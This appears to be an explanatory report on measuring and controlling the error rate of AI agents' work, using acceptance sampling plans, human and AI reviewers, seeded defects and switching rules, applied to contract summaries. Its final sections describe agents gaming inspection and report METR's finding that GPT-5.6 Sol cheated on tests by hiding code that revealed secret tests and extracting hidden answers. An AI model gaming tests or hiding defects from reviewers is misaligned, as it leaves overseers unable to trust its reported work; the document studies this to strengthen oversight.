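Fluent writing and complexity are two reasons people miss faults. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations strongly influenced how people judged a model's answers, and could hide factual errors. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 developers accepted or rejected proposed code revisions, according to a summary by Rahman, Alam and colleagues in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling a revision as written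 by a human or by an AI made no clear difference.

Reviewers may believe that they are harder on AI work than they are. Of the 239 practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored changes. But in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), a note saying the author had used AI made no detectable difference to ratings. In that experiment, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained seeded bugs, under randomly assigned labels. They rated identical code higher when the label gave the author a senior job title. Nearly all of these engineers used AI themselves, so reviewers elsewhere might react differently.

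The company should therefore hide who or what produced each summary, including the model's name and any confidence score. A reviewer who knows that a summary came from a newer and more expensive model might go easier on it, as the engineers did with senior authors. Reviewers might also leave no comment on a faulty summary. In Butler and colleagues' study, some engineers left none even on code with bugs, so the researchers made at least one comment compulsory partway through. The company could similarly use a form where reviewers enter the contract page behind each date and price, which they can't complete without opening the contract.

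Large volumes of work also wear reviewers down. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers reported fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews as AI-assisted changes grew in number and size. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. That may be sensible for code if other tools catch small errors, but a reviewer who reads a contract summary only for its general sense will probably miss a wrong date.

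Records of public code support this, though they conflict in places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. All three results could be true if people now review more of the agents' changes but spend less effort on each. However, these results count reviews and comments, so they don't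 show how many faults reviewers missed.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer could read all 1,000 summaries every week without getting tired, but the company would still have to measure its sensitivity and false-alarm rate, as it would for a human reviewer.

The largest recent test is of code review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 open-source code changes that were later found to contain bugs, and asked AI agents to review each change without telling them it contained a bug. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Five months earlier, the best figure was 47.7%. On a company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project. The test measured only how many known bugs the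 agents found, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

Human reviewers had caught half of the 1,000 bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs they had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so people and agent together found 82.1% (50% + 0.5 × 64.2%). The researchers chose the even split, so the 50% doesn't measure how good human reviewers are.

Yang and colleagues also saw agents accept misleading descriptions of a change instead of checking the code. An AI reviewer of contract summaries should therefore get the contract and the summary, but not the summarizing agent's account of how it did the work.

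*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) reports a smaller test that is closer to contract summaries. Researchers deliberately put errors into a table of facts taken from ten publications and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of random text. It missed every entry that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and it cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries. Models have improved a great deal since, so these rates are probably out of date. The false page references are a reason not to accept an AI reviewer's citations as proof that it checked the source.

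Giving reviewers an AI's comments may help less than hoped. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't.

### Why a second model's approval is weak evidence

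Suppose one AI reviewer misses 30% of defective summaries. If a second also misses 30%, and its misses have nothing to do with the first one's, only 9% of defective summaries get past both. But models tend to fail on the same items. If m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m^2+\rho m(1-m)$$

If two models each catch 70% of defects and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.56, the probability that both miss a given defect is 0.09 + 0.56 × 0.21, or about 21%. Adding the second model therefore raises sensitivity from 70% to 79%, compared with 91% if the models' misses were independent.

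The value of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. In a panel of ten open-weight judges, made up of five smaller models with two prompts each, the correlation was only 0.21, but the ten votes still carried only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Correlations on contract errors could be higher or lower.

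Other studies found the same pattern with different methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

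The agent that wrote the summary is usually a language model too. If the reviewing model would misread the same clause in the same way, it will approve the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports this happening when one model was used to mark others. The marking model counted wrong answers as right when it had made the same error, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models. An AI reviewer's sensitivity can therefore be higher on randomly chosen mistakes than on the mistakes the agent makes.

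A check is more independent when it relies on different information. For cancellation dates, a program could compare the summary with the company's contract database, or a person could look at the signed contract. Both engineers Manji surveyed said their reviews had been useful when they tested a change against something outside the change.

### Correcting an AI reviewer with a human sample

A company can use an AI reviewer's cheap judgements on the whole lot if people check a random part of them. Suppose the AI reads all 1,000 summaries and fails 50. Taken at face value, the defect rate is 5%. Human reviewers then draw 20 of the 50 failed summaries at random and find that 12 are really defective. They also draw 60 of the 950 passed summaries and find one defective. Weighting each result by the group's share of the lot gives

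$$\hat p=0.05\times\frac{12}{20}+0.95\times\frac{1}{60}\approx 4.6\%$$

The estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Without the AI, 80 random human reviews would give a standard error of about 2.3 points, and reviewers would need to read nearly 160 summaries to get it down to 1.7. The AI helps because it has put most of the defective summaries in a small group. An AI that failed summaries at random would not reduce the standard error.

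Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the summaries the AI passed. One defective summary in 60 is a rate of 1.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from nearly zero to 8.9%. Using all the human reviews on summaries the AI failed would therefore be a mistake. The calculation also assumes that the human reviewers are right. If they miss defects too, the company has to correct for their sensitivity.

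Some firms already have people check a random sample of their agents' work. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed practitioners working on 86 deployed systems. Of those who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people and 52% used a model as a judge, often together. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had people review its work. The judge gives each output a confidence score, experts review the low-confidence outputs, and people also check a random share of the high-confidence ones. One team that does this has an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval.

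Without that random share, nobody would see the cases where the agent was wrong but the judge was confident. Pan and colleagues don't report how many high-confidence outputs the teams check or how many errors they find. Those counts determine how many defective outputs could remain undetected. If a judge is confident about 800 of the week's summaries and reviewers find no defective ones in a random sample of 60, up to 39 of the 800 (about 5%) could still be defective at 95% confidence.

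For an accept-or-reject decision, the company can use the AI as a filter. People check and correct every summary it fails. The summaries it passes become the lot, and human reviewers sample from it and apply the plan as usual. Only the human reviewers' judgments are counted, so correlated errors can't make the lot look better than it is.

### Measuring sensitivity with seeded defects

To seed defects, somebody who isn't reviewing that week copies summaries known to be correct, puts one error into each copy, and mixes the copies into the sample. The reviewers know the company does this, but not when or how often. Afterwards, the same person removes the altered copies so that nobody relies on them, and leaves them out of the count for the lot.

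If reviewers find 12 of 20 seeded defects, their estimated sensitivity is 60%. Klie and colleagues recommend exact Clopper–Pearson intervals for proportions like this one, which gives a 95% interval of 36% to 81%. The limits are set so that reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of finding 12 or more of the defects if their true sensitivity were 36%, and the same chance of finding 12 or fewer if it were 81%.

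This wide range also makes the true defect rate uncertain. If the reviewers have failed 27 of 800 summaries over ten weeks, an apparent rate of 3.4%, and their false-alarm rate is 1%, the true rate is 4% at a sensitivity of 60%, 3.0% at 81% and 6.8% at 36%. Finding 60 of 100 seeds would narrow the interval for sensitivity to between 50% and 70%.

Seeds take up reading time, so 20 in one week would leave room for only 60 real summaries. Four a week is easier to manage, but reaching 100 would then take 25 weeks, and the reviewers may have changed by then. An AI reviewer can check hundreds of seeds in an afternoon.

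The seeds also need to resemble the agent's real mistakes. If they are easier to spot, the company will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Three of the error types in the table are adapted to contracts from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts. The misplaced entries come from the data extraction test.

| Type of planted error | Example in a contract summary |
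|---|---|
| A number that contradicts the source | Gives the annual fee as €45,000 instead of €54,000 |
| A claim stronger than the source supports | Says the supplier "must" replace faulty goods where the contract says "may" |
| A reversed conclusion | Says the customer can cancel early where the contract rules it out |
| An entry in the wrong place | Gives one client's payment terms in another client's summary |

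The best errors to plant are mistakes the agent has made before, especially ones that reviewers missed and somebody discovered later. The company should record results separately for each type of error, because an average detection rate of 60% could mean that reviewers find every wrong fee and almost no missing clauses. Even realistic planted errors only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. If an agent's defects have come to take forms that reviewers tend to miss, many more of them could get past the same reviewers.

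To measure false alarms, which seeded defects don't capture, a second person rereads the summaries that reviewers failed and counts the good ones. If reviewers read 800 summaries and wrongly failed eight, their false-alarm rate is about 1%. The rereading takes little time, since reviewers fail only a few summaries a week. The company should keep the original verdicts on record, because the correction for s and f works only on the reviewers' own count, before anyone has removed the false alarms.

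## Acting on the result, from lot to lot

Once the reviewers have read their 80 summaries and counted the defectives, the company has to decide what to do with the other 920. Rejecting a lot protects nobody if people use it later anyway, so the company needs rules for rejected lots before it rejects one.

### What acceptance and rejection commit the company to

People may use every summary in an accepted lot, but if the sample contained two defective ones, the reviewers should still correct them. In the 1963 version of its standard, the Department of Defense kept the right to refuse any defective unit found during inspection, even in an accepted lot. It could also reject a whole lot at once over a single critical defect.

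The 1989 version adds that "accept" describes only the outcome of the sampling plan and does not commit the government to take the product. The company could make the same distinction by writing down what people may do with an accepted summary. For example, it might let contract managers plan their year from accepted summaries but tell them to check the contract itself before they cancel anything.

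If the company rejects a lot, nobody should rely on any of its 1,000 summaries until somebody has dealt with the lot. Correcting only the defectives in the sample leaves most of the lot's defectives in place, among the unread summaries. Pan writes in an essay on tianpan.co that the sample is there to judge the process, not to catch individual defects.

A rejection also casts doubt on earlier lots. Suppose a prompt edit some weeks ago raised the defect rate to 2%. Each lot since then had a 78.4% chance of acceptance, so on average the company accepts 3.6 such lots before it rejects one, with about 18 unread defectives in each. Pan's advice to audit recent output is therefore sound, and the audit should go back at least to the last change in the model, prompt or tools.

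### Rectifying inspection and outgoing quality

Dodge and Romig proposed checking every item in a rejected lot and removing the defectives, which statisticians call *rectifying inspection*. Unlike sampling alone, it allows inspectors to calculate the average quality of the work that reaches users.

Say the agent has a steady defect rate p. If a lot of N units passes, the reviewers have corrected the n units in the sample, and the only defectives left are among the N − n unread units, about p(N − n) of them. If the lot fails, the reviewers check everything and none are left. The *average outgoing quality*, or AOQ, is therefore

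$$\text{AOQ}=p\,P_a(p)\,\frac{N-n}{N}$$

The average number of units the reviewers read per lot is n + (1 − Pₐ)(N − n). For the plan (80, 2) and lots of 1,000, the two formulas give:

| True defect rate | Average outgoing defect rate | Average number of summaries read per lot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88% | 123 |
| 2% | 1.44% | 278 |
| 3% | 1.57% | 477 |
| 4% | 1.38% | 655 |
| 5% | 1.06% | 788 |
| 10% | 0.10% | 990 |

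The outgoing defect rate peaks at just under 1.6%, when the agent's own defect rate is about 2.8%. This peak is the *average outgoing quality limit*. Work from a worse agent has fewer defects after review because the reviewers reject almost every lot and so read almost everything.

The company in the example cannot guarantee this limit because its reviewers don't have enough time. At a true rate of 3%, about 43% of lots fail, and the reviewers would have to read an average of 477 summaries a week, six times what they have time for. A single rejected lot adds 920 summaries, which would take them eleven and a half weeks to read. Even at a true rate of 1%, they would have to read an average of 123 a week, which is still too many. Only companies that can bring in extra reviewers whenever a lot fails can guarantee the 1.6% limit.

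For those companies, the average can still hide large differences between weeks. With an agent that gets 4% of summaries wrong, the outgoing rate of 1.38% averages weeks in which 3.7% of the summaries are wrong and weeks in which none are. Somebody who relies on a single week's summaries therefore gets an error rate of either 3.7% or zero.

The limit also holds only if reviewers catch every defective. If they recognise 60% of defectives and raise no false alarms, they reject fewer lots and leave defectives in the ones they check. The outgoing rate is then 3.1% when 4% of the agent's work is defective, and 4.7% when 10% is. It keeps rising as the agent gets worse, so there is no useful upper limit.

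### Rejected lots that nobody has time to read

Buyers of manufactured goods can also return the lot to the manufacturer, buy it at a lower price, check every unit, or scrap it (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974, *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*). Each of these options has a rough equivalent for summaries.

Scrapping a lot costs less than it does in a factory, since the agent can cheaply make another 1,000 summaries. But somebody still needs to know what the contracts say. If people will consult only 50 of them before the next delivery, the company can scrap the lot and have those people read the contracts. Or it can keep the lot, mark every summary as unchecked, and have a reviewer compare each one with its contract the first time somebody needs it. This is close to buying a rejected lot at a lower price, because the company gets some use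 from the lot without trusting it. It works only if people know when they need a summary, and they won't look up a cancellation date if they don't know it is approaching.

Returning the lot to the agent takes little effort, but unless something has changed, the agent will produce another lot at the same defect rate. It will probably misread the same templates in the same way, and its random slips will land on different summaries. Returning the lot makes more sense once the reviewers know why the defectives are wrong. Perhaps all of them give dates from the original contract instead of the latest amendment. Somebody can then correct the prompt, run the agent again on all 1,000 contracts, and sample the result as a new lot. This takes 80 more readings, compared with 920 to check the rest of the original lot.

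The company can also check the whole lot for one kind of defect. *Inspection Sampling Plan C=0* (2021), the US munitions maker GD-OTS's instructions to its suppliers, requires a supplier that finds a defective item in the sample to tell the buyer and inspect every item in the lot for the characteristic that failed. The buyer may ask for more. In the earlier example, checking only the cancellation date took a fifth as long as reading a whole summary, so checking 920 dates would take the reviewers a little over two weeks. A program could check the dates against a contract database in minutes, if such a database exists and is accurate.

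A narrow check removes only the defects it looks for. If 25 of the lot's 40 defective summaries are wrong only in the date, correcting the dates leaves 15 defective, a rate of 1.5%. The company should therefore draw a fresh sample after the correction and check every field in it. For an agent's work, it makes sense to find the cause, correct it, rerun the agent or check the affected field, and then sample again. If the second sample also fails, the company should discard the lot, since it has already spent two weeks' reading on it.

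### Resubmitted lots

Taking a fresh sample from a rejected lot has the same effect as redrawing a bad sample. If nobody repairs anything, a lot with 5% defective items passes one draw under (80, 2) about 23% of the time, but at least one of three draws about 54% of the time.

Correcting only the defectives in each failed sample makes this worse. A failed sample from such a lot contains nearly five defectives on average, so correcting them lowers the lot's defect rate slightly and makes the next sample more likely to pass. The chance of passing within three samples rises to about 65%, but a lot that passes on the third sample is still about 4% defective.

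The 1963 version of the military standard guarded against this by allowing a supplier to resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every unit and removing or correcting any defective ones. The buyer then decided whether to apply normal or stricter inspection, and whether to recheck every class of defect or only the one that had caused the rejection. The 1989 version has no such clause.

A US military specification for semiconductors, *MIL-PRF-19500P*, is stricter still. A manufacturer may resubmit certain failed lots only once, and must label them and keep them separate from new lots. Before resubmitting a lot, it must analyse every failed device, show that rescreening can remove the fault, and rescreen the whole lot. The second sample is twice the usual size and must contain no failures.

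For contract summaries, that would mean reading 160 and accepting the lot only if all were correct. A lot with 5% defectives would almost never pass, and a lot with 1% would pass only 20% of the time. A lot with one defective per 1,000, as a thorough repair might leave, would pass 85% of the time. The rule suits a lot that somebody has actually repaired, but reading 160 summaries would take all of the reviewers' time for the next two weeks.

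The company can adopt most of these safeguards at little cost. It should allow one resubmission, keep both results on file together, and require a written account of what caused the defects and what was changed. If the agent reruns the same contracts with the same model, prompt and tools, the output counts as a resubmission even though every file is new. Otherwise an operator could rerun the agent until the lot passed.

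Fixing the cause of the defects matters more than fixing the lot. If a company corrects 40 defective summaries but doesn't change the prompt that produced them, it will get about 40 more next week.

### The switching rules

The plan (80, 2) is lenient by itself, and the standards make up for this with their switching rules. As Department of Defense rules from 1989 apply to the weekly summaries, the steps are:

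1. Start on *normal inspection*, with the plan (80, 2).
2. Move to *tightened inspection* as soon as two lots out of any five in a row, or fewer, have failed. The tightened plan for the example is (80, 1).
3. Return to normal inspection when five lots in a row have passed tightened inspection.
4. Stop accepting lots by sampling if the number of failures during one spell of tightened inspection reaches five. Start again only after somebody has corrected the problem, and then on tightened inspection.
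5. From normal inspection, the company may move to *reduced inspection* if the last ten lots have all passed, their samples contained few enough defectives in total, production is steady, and the people responsible want the change. For this plan, the limit is four defectives in the 800 summaries. The reduced sample is 32 summaries.
6. Return from reduced to normal inspection if a lot fails, if production becomes irregular, or if anything else gives a reason to. A reduced sample with two defectives lets the lot pass but also ends reduced inspection. With three, the lot fails.

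Only the first inspection of each lot counts under these rules, so a lot that fails and then passes after repair remains a failure on the agent's record. Each class of defect also has its own record, so the company can use tightened inspection for wrong dates and normal inspection for misspelt names.

| True defect rate | Acceptance, reduced | Acceptance, normal | Acceptance, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
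| 1% | 99.6% | 95% | 81% |
| 2% | 97% | 78% | 52% |
| 4% | 87% | 37.5% | 17% |

Normal and tightened inspection both take 80 readings, so both fit the reviewers' time. Reduced inspection frees 48 readings a week, which the company could use for risky contracts or seeded defects. It is optional, and some buyers do without it. DPSC's *Inspection Procedures for Ration Assembly Operations* (1988), written for inspectors of US military rations, normally limits contractors to normal and tightened inspection. Reduced inspection is risky because a lot with 4% defectives passes it 87% of the time, as the table shows, and a producer could exploit a good record to qualify for it.

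A later US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, adds a condition to the third step. It requires the producer to have five lots accepted and to correct the cause of the defects before returning to normal inspection. Without the second condition, an agent whose defect rate stayed at 2% would have about a 13% chance of returning to normal inspection by passing five lots in a row within its first ten on tightened inspection.

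The rules leave little to the judgement of a manager who wants the summaries on Friday. Cook's *Military Standard 105* compares them to an adaptive clinical trial, which changes as results come in, but only by criteria set beforehand. It also points out that the rules discard information, because they mostly depend on whether lots passed and not on how many defectives each sample contained. An agent whose samples contain exactly two defectives every week has a defect rate of about 2.5%, yet never triggers tightened inspection. Simple rules made sense for procurement clerks with printed tables, but a company with a spreadsheet can follow them and also plot the weekly counts.

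### How the rules behave over many lots

Brown and Rutemiller calculated the long-run effects of the 1963 rules. They modeled the stages of inspection as linked Markov chains, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. The state includes the recent run of passes and failures. For a constant defect rate, the model gives the share of lots that fail and the average number of lots before inspection halts. The table compares their figures for this plan with the failure rate that (80, 2) would have without switching.

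| True defect rate | Lots rejected, (80, 2) alone | Lots rejected, full rules | Average number of lots before a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 664,173 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 661 |
| 1.5% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 59 |
| 2% | 21.6% | 33.1% | 25 |
| 3% | 43.2% | 60.5% | 15 |
| 4% | 62.5% | 77.7% | 13 |

With one lot a week, an agent at the acceptable rate of 1% would run for nearly 13 years before a false halt, while an agent at 4% would be halted after three months. The full rules also reject more bad lots than the plan alone, and fewer good ones because good agents spend part of their time on reduced inspection. A company that copies (80, 2) from the tables but leaves out the switching rules gets only the lenient part of the scheme. The Department of Defense likewise said that the AQL's meaning for a series of lots holds only if users follow all the steps.

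The halt is still slow for an agent that is only moderately bad. If 2% of its summaries are defective, the halt comes after 25 lots on average. By then the company will have accepted about 17 of those lots, containing some 300 defective summaries that nobody read.

These figures come from the 1963 halting rule, which stopped inspection once ten lots in a row had remained on tightened inspection. The 1989 rule stops it after five failures instead, which works better for both kinds of agent. An agent at 4% is halted after about nine lots instead of 13. An agent at 1% that lands on tightened inspection by chance has about a 12% chance of being halted before it returns to normal inspection, compared with 32% under the older rule.

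Some manufacturers, especially in Japan, thought the 1963 rules were too severe on producers whose quality was near the acceptable level. Brown and Rutemiller's companion paper, *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling Scheme*, compared the 1963 rules with a Japanese revision and with a simpler set of their own. Their rules drop the limit on total defectives and allow reduced inspection after ten accepted lots in a row, or 14 if a lot has failed since normal inspection began.

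A plan with a sample of 200 and an AQL of 0.4% has an expected 0.8 defectives per sample at the AQL, the same as (80, 2) at 1%. With this plan, the military rules accepted 94.7% of lots at the AQL, the Japanese rules 93.3% and the simpler rules 96.8%. At three times the AQL, the shares were 23.7%, 17.3% and 23.8%. These figures count ten rejected lots after every halt. Compared with the military rules, the simpler rules accepted more good lots and hardly any more bad ones, which is encouraging for a company that wants rules its staff can remember.

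Both papers assume that the defect rate never changes, though the authors acknowledge that inspection exists to guard against sudden rises. Under that assumption, sampling can cost more than not inspecting at all. In their cost example, a manufacturer with 4% defectives pays $1.36 an item under the sampling rules and $1.60 if inspectors check everything. Checking nothing would have cost $1.20 an item, with replacement costs of $30 for each defective that gets through. This is consistent with Deming's rule.

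### Agents that deliver a stream

Some agents don't deliver in weekly batches. A coding agent might open a pull request every few minutes, and its users may not want to wait until Friday for a verdict. Dodge dealt with the same problem on conveyor belts in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, which he published in 1943. His plan, known as CSP-1, needs two numbers, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) calls i, the clearing number, and f, the sampling fraction. It works like this:

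1. Inspect every unit in the order of production until i units in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f of the units.
3. On finding a defective, go back to inspecting every unit.

With a steady defect rate p, and q for 1 − p, full inspection lasts (1 − qⁱ)/(pqⁱ) units on average, and the sampling stage lasts 1/(fp) units before a defective turns up. The average share of units that inspectors read is therefore

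$$F=\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

and the average outgoing defect rate is p(1 − F), if they correct every defective they find. Suppose the company clears the agent after 50 good summaries in a row and then reads one in 20. The table compares this with rectifying inspection under (80, 2).

| True defect rate | Read per 1,000, continuous plan | Outgoing rate, continuous plan | Read per 1,000, (80, 2) | Outgoing rate, (80, 2) |
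|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 0.92% | 123 | 0.88% |
| 2% | 126 | 1.75% | 278 | 1.44% |
| 3% | 194 | 2.42% | 477 | 1.57% |
| 5% | 406 | 2.97% | 788 | 1.06% |

At 1%, the continuous plan takes exactly the time the reviewers have. Its outgoing limit is about 3.0%, nearly twice the lot plan's, because reviewers read much less under it when the agent does poor work.

During full inspection, nobody should use a summary before a reviewer has read it. The company can pause the agent until the reviewers catch up, which is easier than stopping a factory. With a defect rate of 4%, reviewers read an average of 167 summaries, about two weeks' work, to get 50 good ones in a row. At 10%, they would need to read more than 1,900, which would effectively halt the work.

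Dodge assumed that production was in *statistical control*, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant chance that each unit is defective, independent of the others. Agents whose errors come in groups don't meet that condition. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without it, though the limit can be very different. In the worst pattern for the example, the agent produces 50 good summaries and then only defective ones until a reviewer samples one, on average the twentieth. Nineteen of every 70 summaries, or 27%, would then go out defective. An agent is unlikely to do this by accident, but a prompt change soon after clearance could have a similar effect for a while.

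Under CSP-1, Dodge's original plan, a single mistake found while sampling sends the reviewers back to full inspection, which seems a heavy response to an error as small as a misspelt name. According to Hryniewicz's survey of later plans, many people, including Dodge himself, modified CSP-1 to remove its undesirable features. Derman and colleagues, for example, changed what inspectors do when they find a defective item while sampling.

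*Skip-lot sampling* applies the same idea to whole lots. The company inspects every lot until, say, eight in a row have passed. After that, it gives each week's lot a one-in-four chance of inspection and accepts the others unread, until a lot fails. If the agent's defect rate stays at 1%, the reviewers inspect about a third of the lots and read an average of 26 summaries a week.

Skipping lots saves work, but the company is slower to notice when an agent gets worse. If the defect rate of an agent with a good record suddenly rises to 4%, the company takes 6.4 weeks on average to reject a lot, and accepts more than five bad ones in the meantime. Under reduced inspection, with 32 readings every week, the company returns to normal inspection after 2.7 weeks on average. Skipping lots makes sense when each inspection has a fixed cost, such as opening a container or booking a laboratory. Contract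 review has almost no fixed cost, so reduced inspection is the better reward for a reliable agent.

### When a change should erase the record

Switching rules, clearance and skip-lot sampling all use the agent's past record as evidence about its next lot. A new model or prompt weakens that evidence, so the company has to decide how much of the record still to count.

The military rules suggest how to treat an agent that has changed. Irregular production, or any other condition that warrants it, ends reduced inspection, but only five accepted lots end tightened inspection. By the same logic, if an agent changes while it is on reduced inspection or the company is skipping its lots, it returns to normal inspection and has to earn the lighter treatment again with ten accepted lots. An agent on tightened inspection stays there after a change, and a recent failure still counts towards the next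 switch.

Keeping an agent's record after a fix is harsh on an operator who has just repaired it, but a supposed fix may not work, and if every edit cleared the record, an operator could escape tightened inspection by changing a word in the prompt. The delay for a repaired agent is modest. If its defect rate has fallen to 0.5%, it has a 73% chance of passing the next five tightened inspections and then returning to normal inspection. The same caution applies after a halt. *MIL-STD-1916* allows the government to stop accepting a product until the causes of the defects are gone, and sampling then restarts at the tightened stage.

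If a team edits its prompts every week, erasing good records keeps its agents from ever reaching reduced inspection. This is usually right, because ten accepted lots from ten different prompts are weak evidence about the eleventh. But it also discourages small improvements. The company can soften the rule by testing a change before using it. After ten weeks of normal inspection, it has 800 contracts whose summaries reviewers have checked and corrected. It can run the new version on those contracts, have a program list the fields that differ from the corrected summaries, and ask reviewers to read only those. If the new version makes no more mistakes than the old one did, the company has some grounds for keeping the record.

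Such a test covers only the kinds of contract the company has already seen, and it carries over any mistakes the reviewers missed. It is good enough for a reworded instruction or a new output template. A new model, a new source of contracts or a new tool can cause failures that the old contracts don't reveal, so the company should return to normal inspection after any of these changes, however well the test went.

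## How a gaming agent breaks the scheme's assumptions

Acceptance sampling treats a producer's mistakes as accidents unrelated to the inspection. A gaming agent's mistakes depend on what the inspection catches, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose the operator tries two prompts. With the first, 4% of the summaries are defective, and reviewers recognise every defective one they read. With the second, 10% are defective, but reviewers recognise only a fifth of those they read. The plan (80, 2) accepts 37.5% of lots made with the first prompt and 78% of lots made with the second. An operator who keeps whichever prompt passes more often will choose the second, although it produces two and a half times as many defective summaries.

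### What the random draw still guarantees

An agent gains nothing by hiding its defective summaries in particular places, because the sample is drawn at random. Provided that reviewers recognise defective summaries, the chance that a single closed lot is accepted depends on how many it contains, not on where they are or how they got there.

For example, if a lot has five summaries and reviewers read two at random, they are equally likely to draw any of ten pairs. If summaries 1 and 2 are defective, three of those pairs miss both: 3 and 4, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5. If summaries 2 and 5 are defective, three pairs again miss both: 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 3 and 4. The chance of missing both is 30% whichever two are defective.

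Arranging the defectives within a weekly lot doesn't help the agent if reviewers sample at random. The exact formula for the chance of acceptance depends only on the lot size, the number of defectives, the sample size and the acceptance number. A lot of 1,000 with 40 defectives passes about 36% of the time whether the agent scatters them, puts them all in one client's folder or leaves them for the last 40 contracts of the week. The Department of Defense defines a sample as units that inspectors select at random "without regard to their quality". Reviewers who took whole groups of summaries from a few clients would lose the protection that random selection gives against any arrangement.

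The agent can still vary the number of defectives from week to week. This doesn't help it either, because each lot's chance of passing depends only on how many defectives it contains.

The limit on average outgoing quality also still holds if the company keeps to (80, 2) and can check every rejected lot in full. The agent does the most damage with 28 defectives in a lot, which leave about 16 in use on average after inspection. An agent that changed its defect rate every week, even in response to earlier results, therefore couldn't push the long-run outgoing rate above about 1.6%. Dodge's continuous plan is more vulnerable. Its inspectors decide how closely to check based on the units that came just before, so Lieberman's worst pattern could let through 27% defectives.

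These guarantees require a closed lot and an unpredictable draw, both of which the company can ensure. They also require reviewers to recognise a defective summary when they read one, which depends partly on the agent's work.

### Defects that reviewers do not recognise

If reviewers raise no false alarms, the defect rate they appear to find is the true rate multiplied by their sensitivity. For a lot in which 10% of the summaries are defective, the plan (80, 2) gives:

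| Share of defective summaries that reviewers recognise | Apparent defect rate | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1% |
| 60% | 6% | 13% |
| 40% | 4% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 78% |
| 10% | 1% | 95% |

At a sensitivity of 20%, reviewers would need to read about 400 summaries, which is five weeks' work, to get roughly the protection that reading 80 was meant to give. Reading all 1,000 would not help with a kind of defect they never recognise.

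A company can measure low sensitivity and correct for it if the sensitivity stays constant, but gaming changes it. Suppose 5% of summaries have a wrong date, which reviewers recognise 90% of the time, and another 5% leave out an important clause, which they recognise 10% of the time. Overall, reviewers recognise half of the defective summaries, so the lot appears to be 5% defective. The operator then adds a step that corrects every date. Only half as many summaries are now defective, but reviewers recognise just 10% of them. The lot appears to be 0.5% defective and passes 99% of the time. A company that still assumes a sensitivity of 50% will estimate the true rate at 1%, when it is 5%.

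In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and the result depended on recognising bad work (METR, 2026). The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The result is a *50% time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

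METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on what METR did with such attempts:

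| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

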